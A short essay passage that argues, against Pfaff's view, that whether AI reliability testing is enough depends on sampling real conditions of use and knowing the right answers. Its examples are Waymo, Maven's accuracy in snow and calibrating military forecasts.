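Waymo is the best evidence for Pfaff's view of bounded tasks. Its cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles in a few cities, and when one crashes, the company usually finds out at once. Few military classifiers get that much use in the conditions they are meant for, or such quick news of their errors. Maven's scores fell in snow, even though identifying a vehicle looks like a bounded task, and an army at war often cannot check what it hit. Whether reliability testing is enough depends more on whether testers can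 sample the conditions of use and learn the right answers than on the type of task.

By the same standard, some predictions are more testable than Pfaff allows. Nobody can say whether a single 70% forecast that an enemy brigade will move this week was correct, but after 200 such forecasts a staff can check the model's calibration by counting how many brigades moved.
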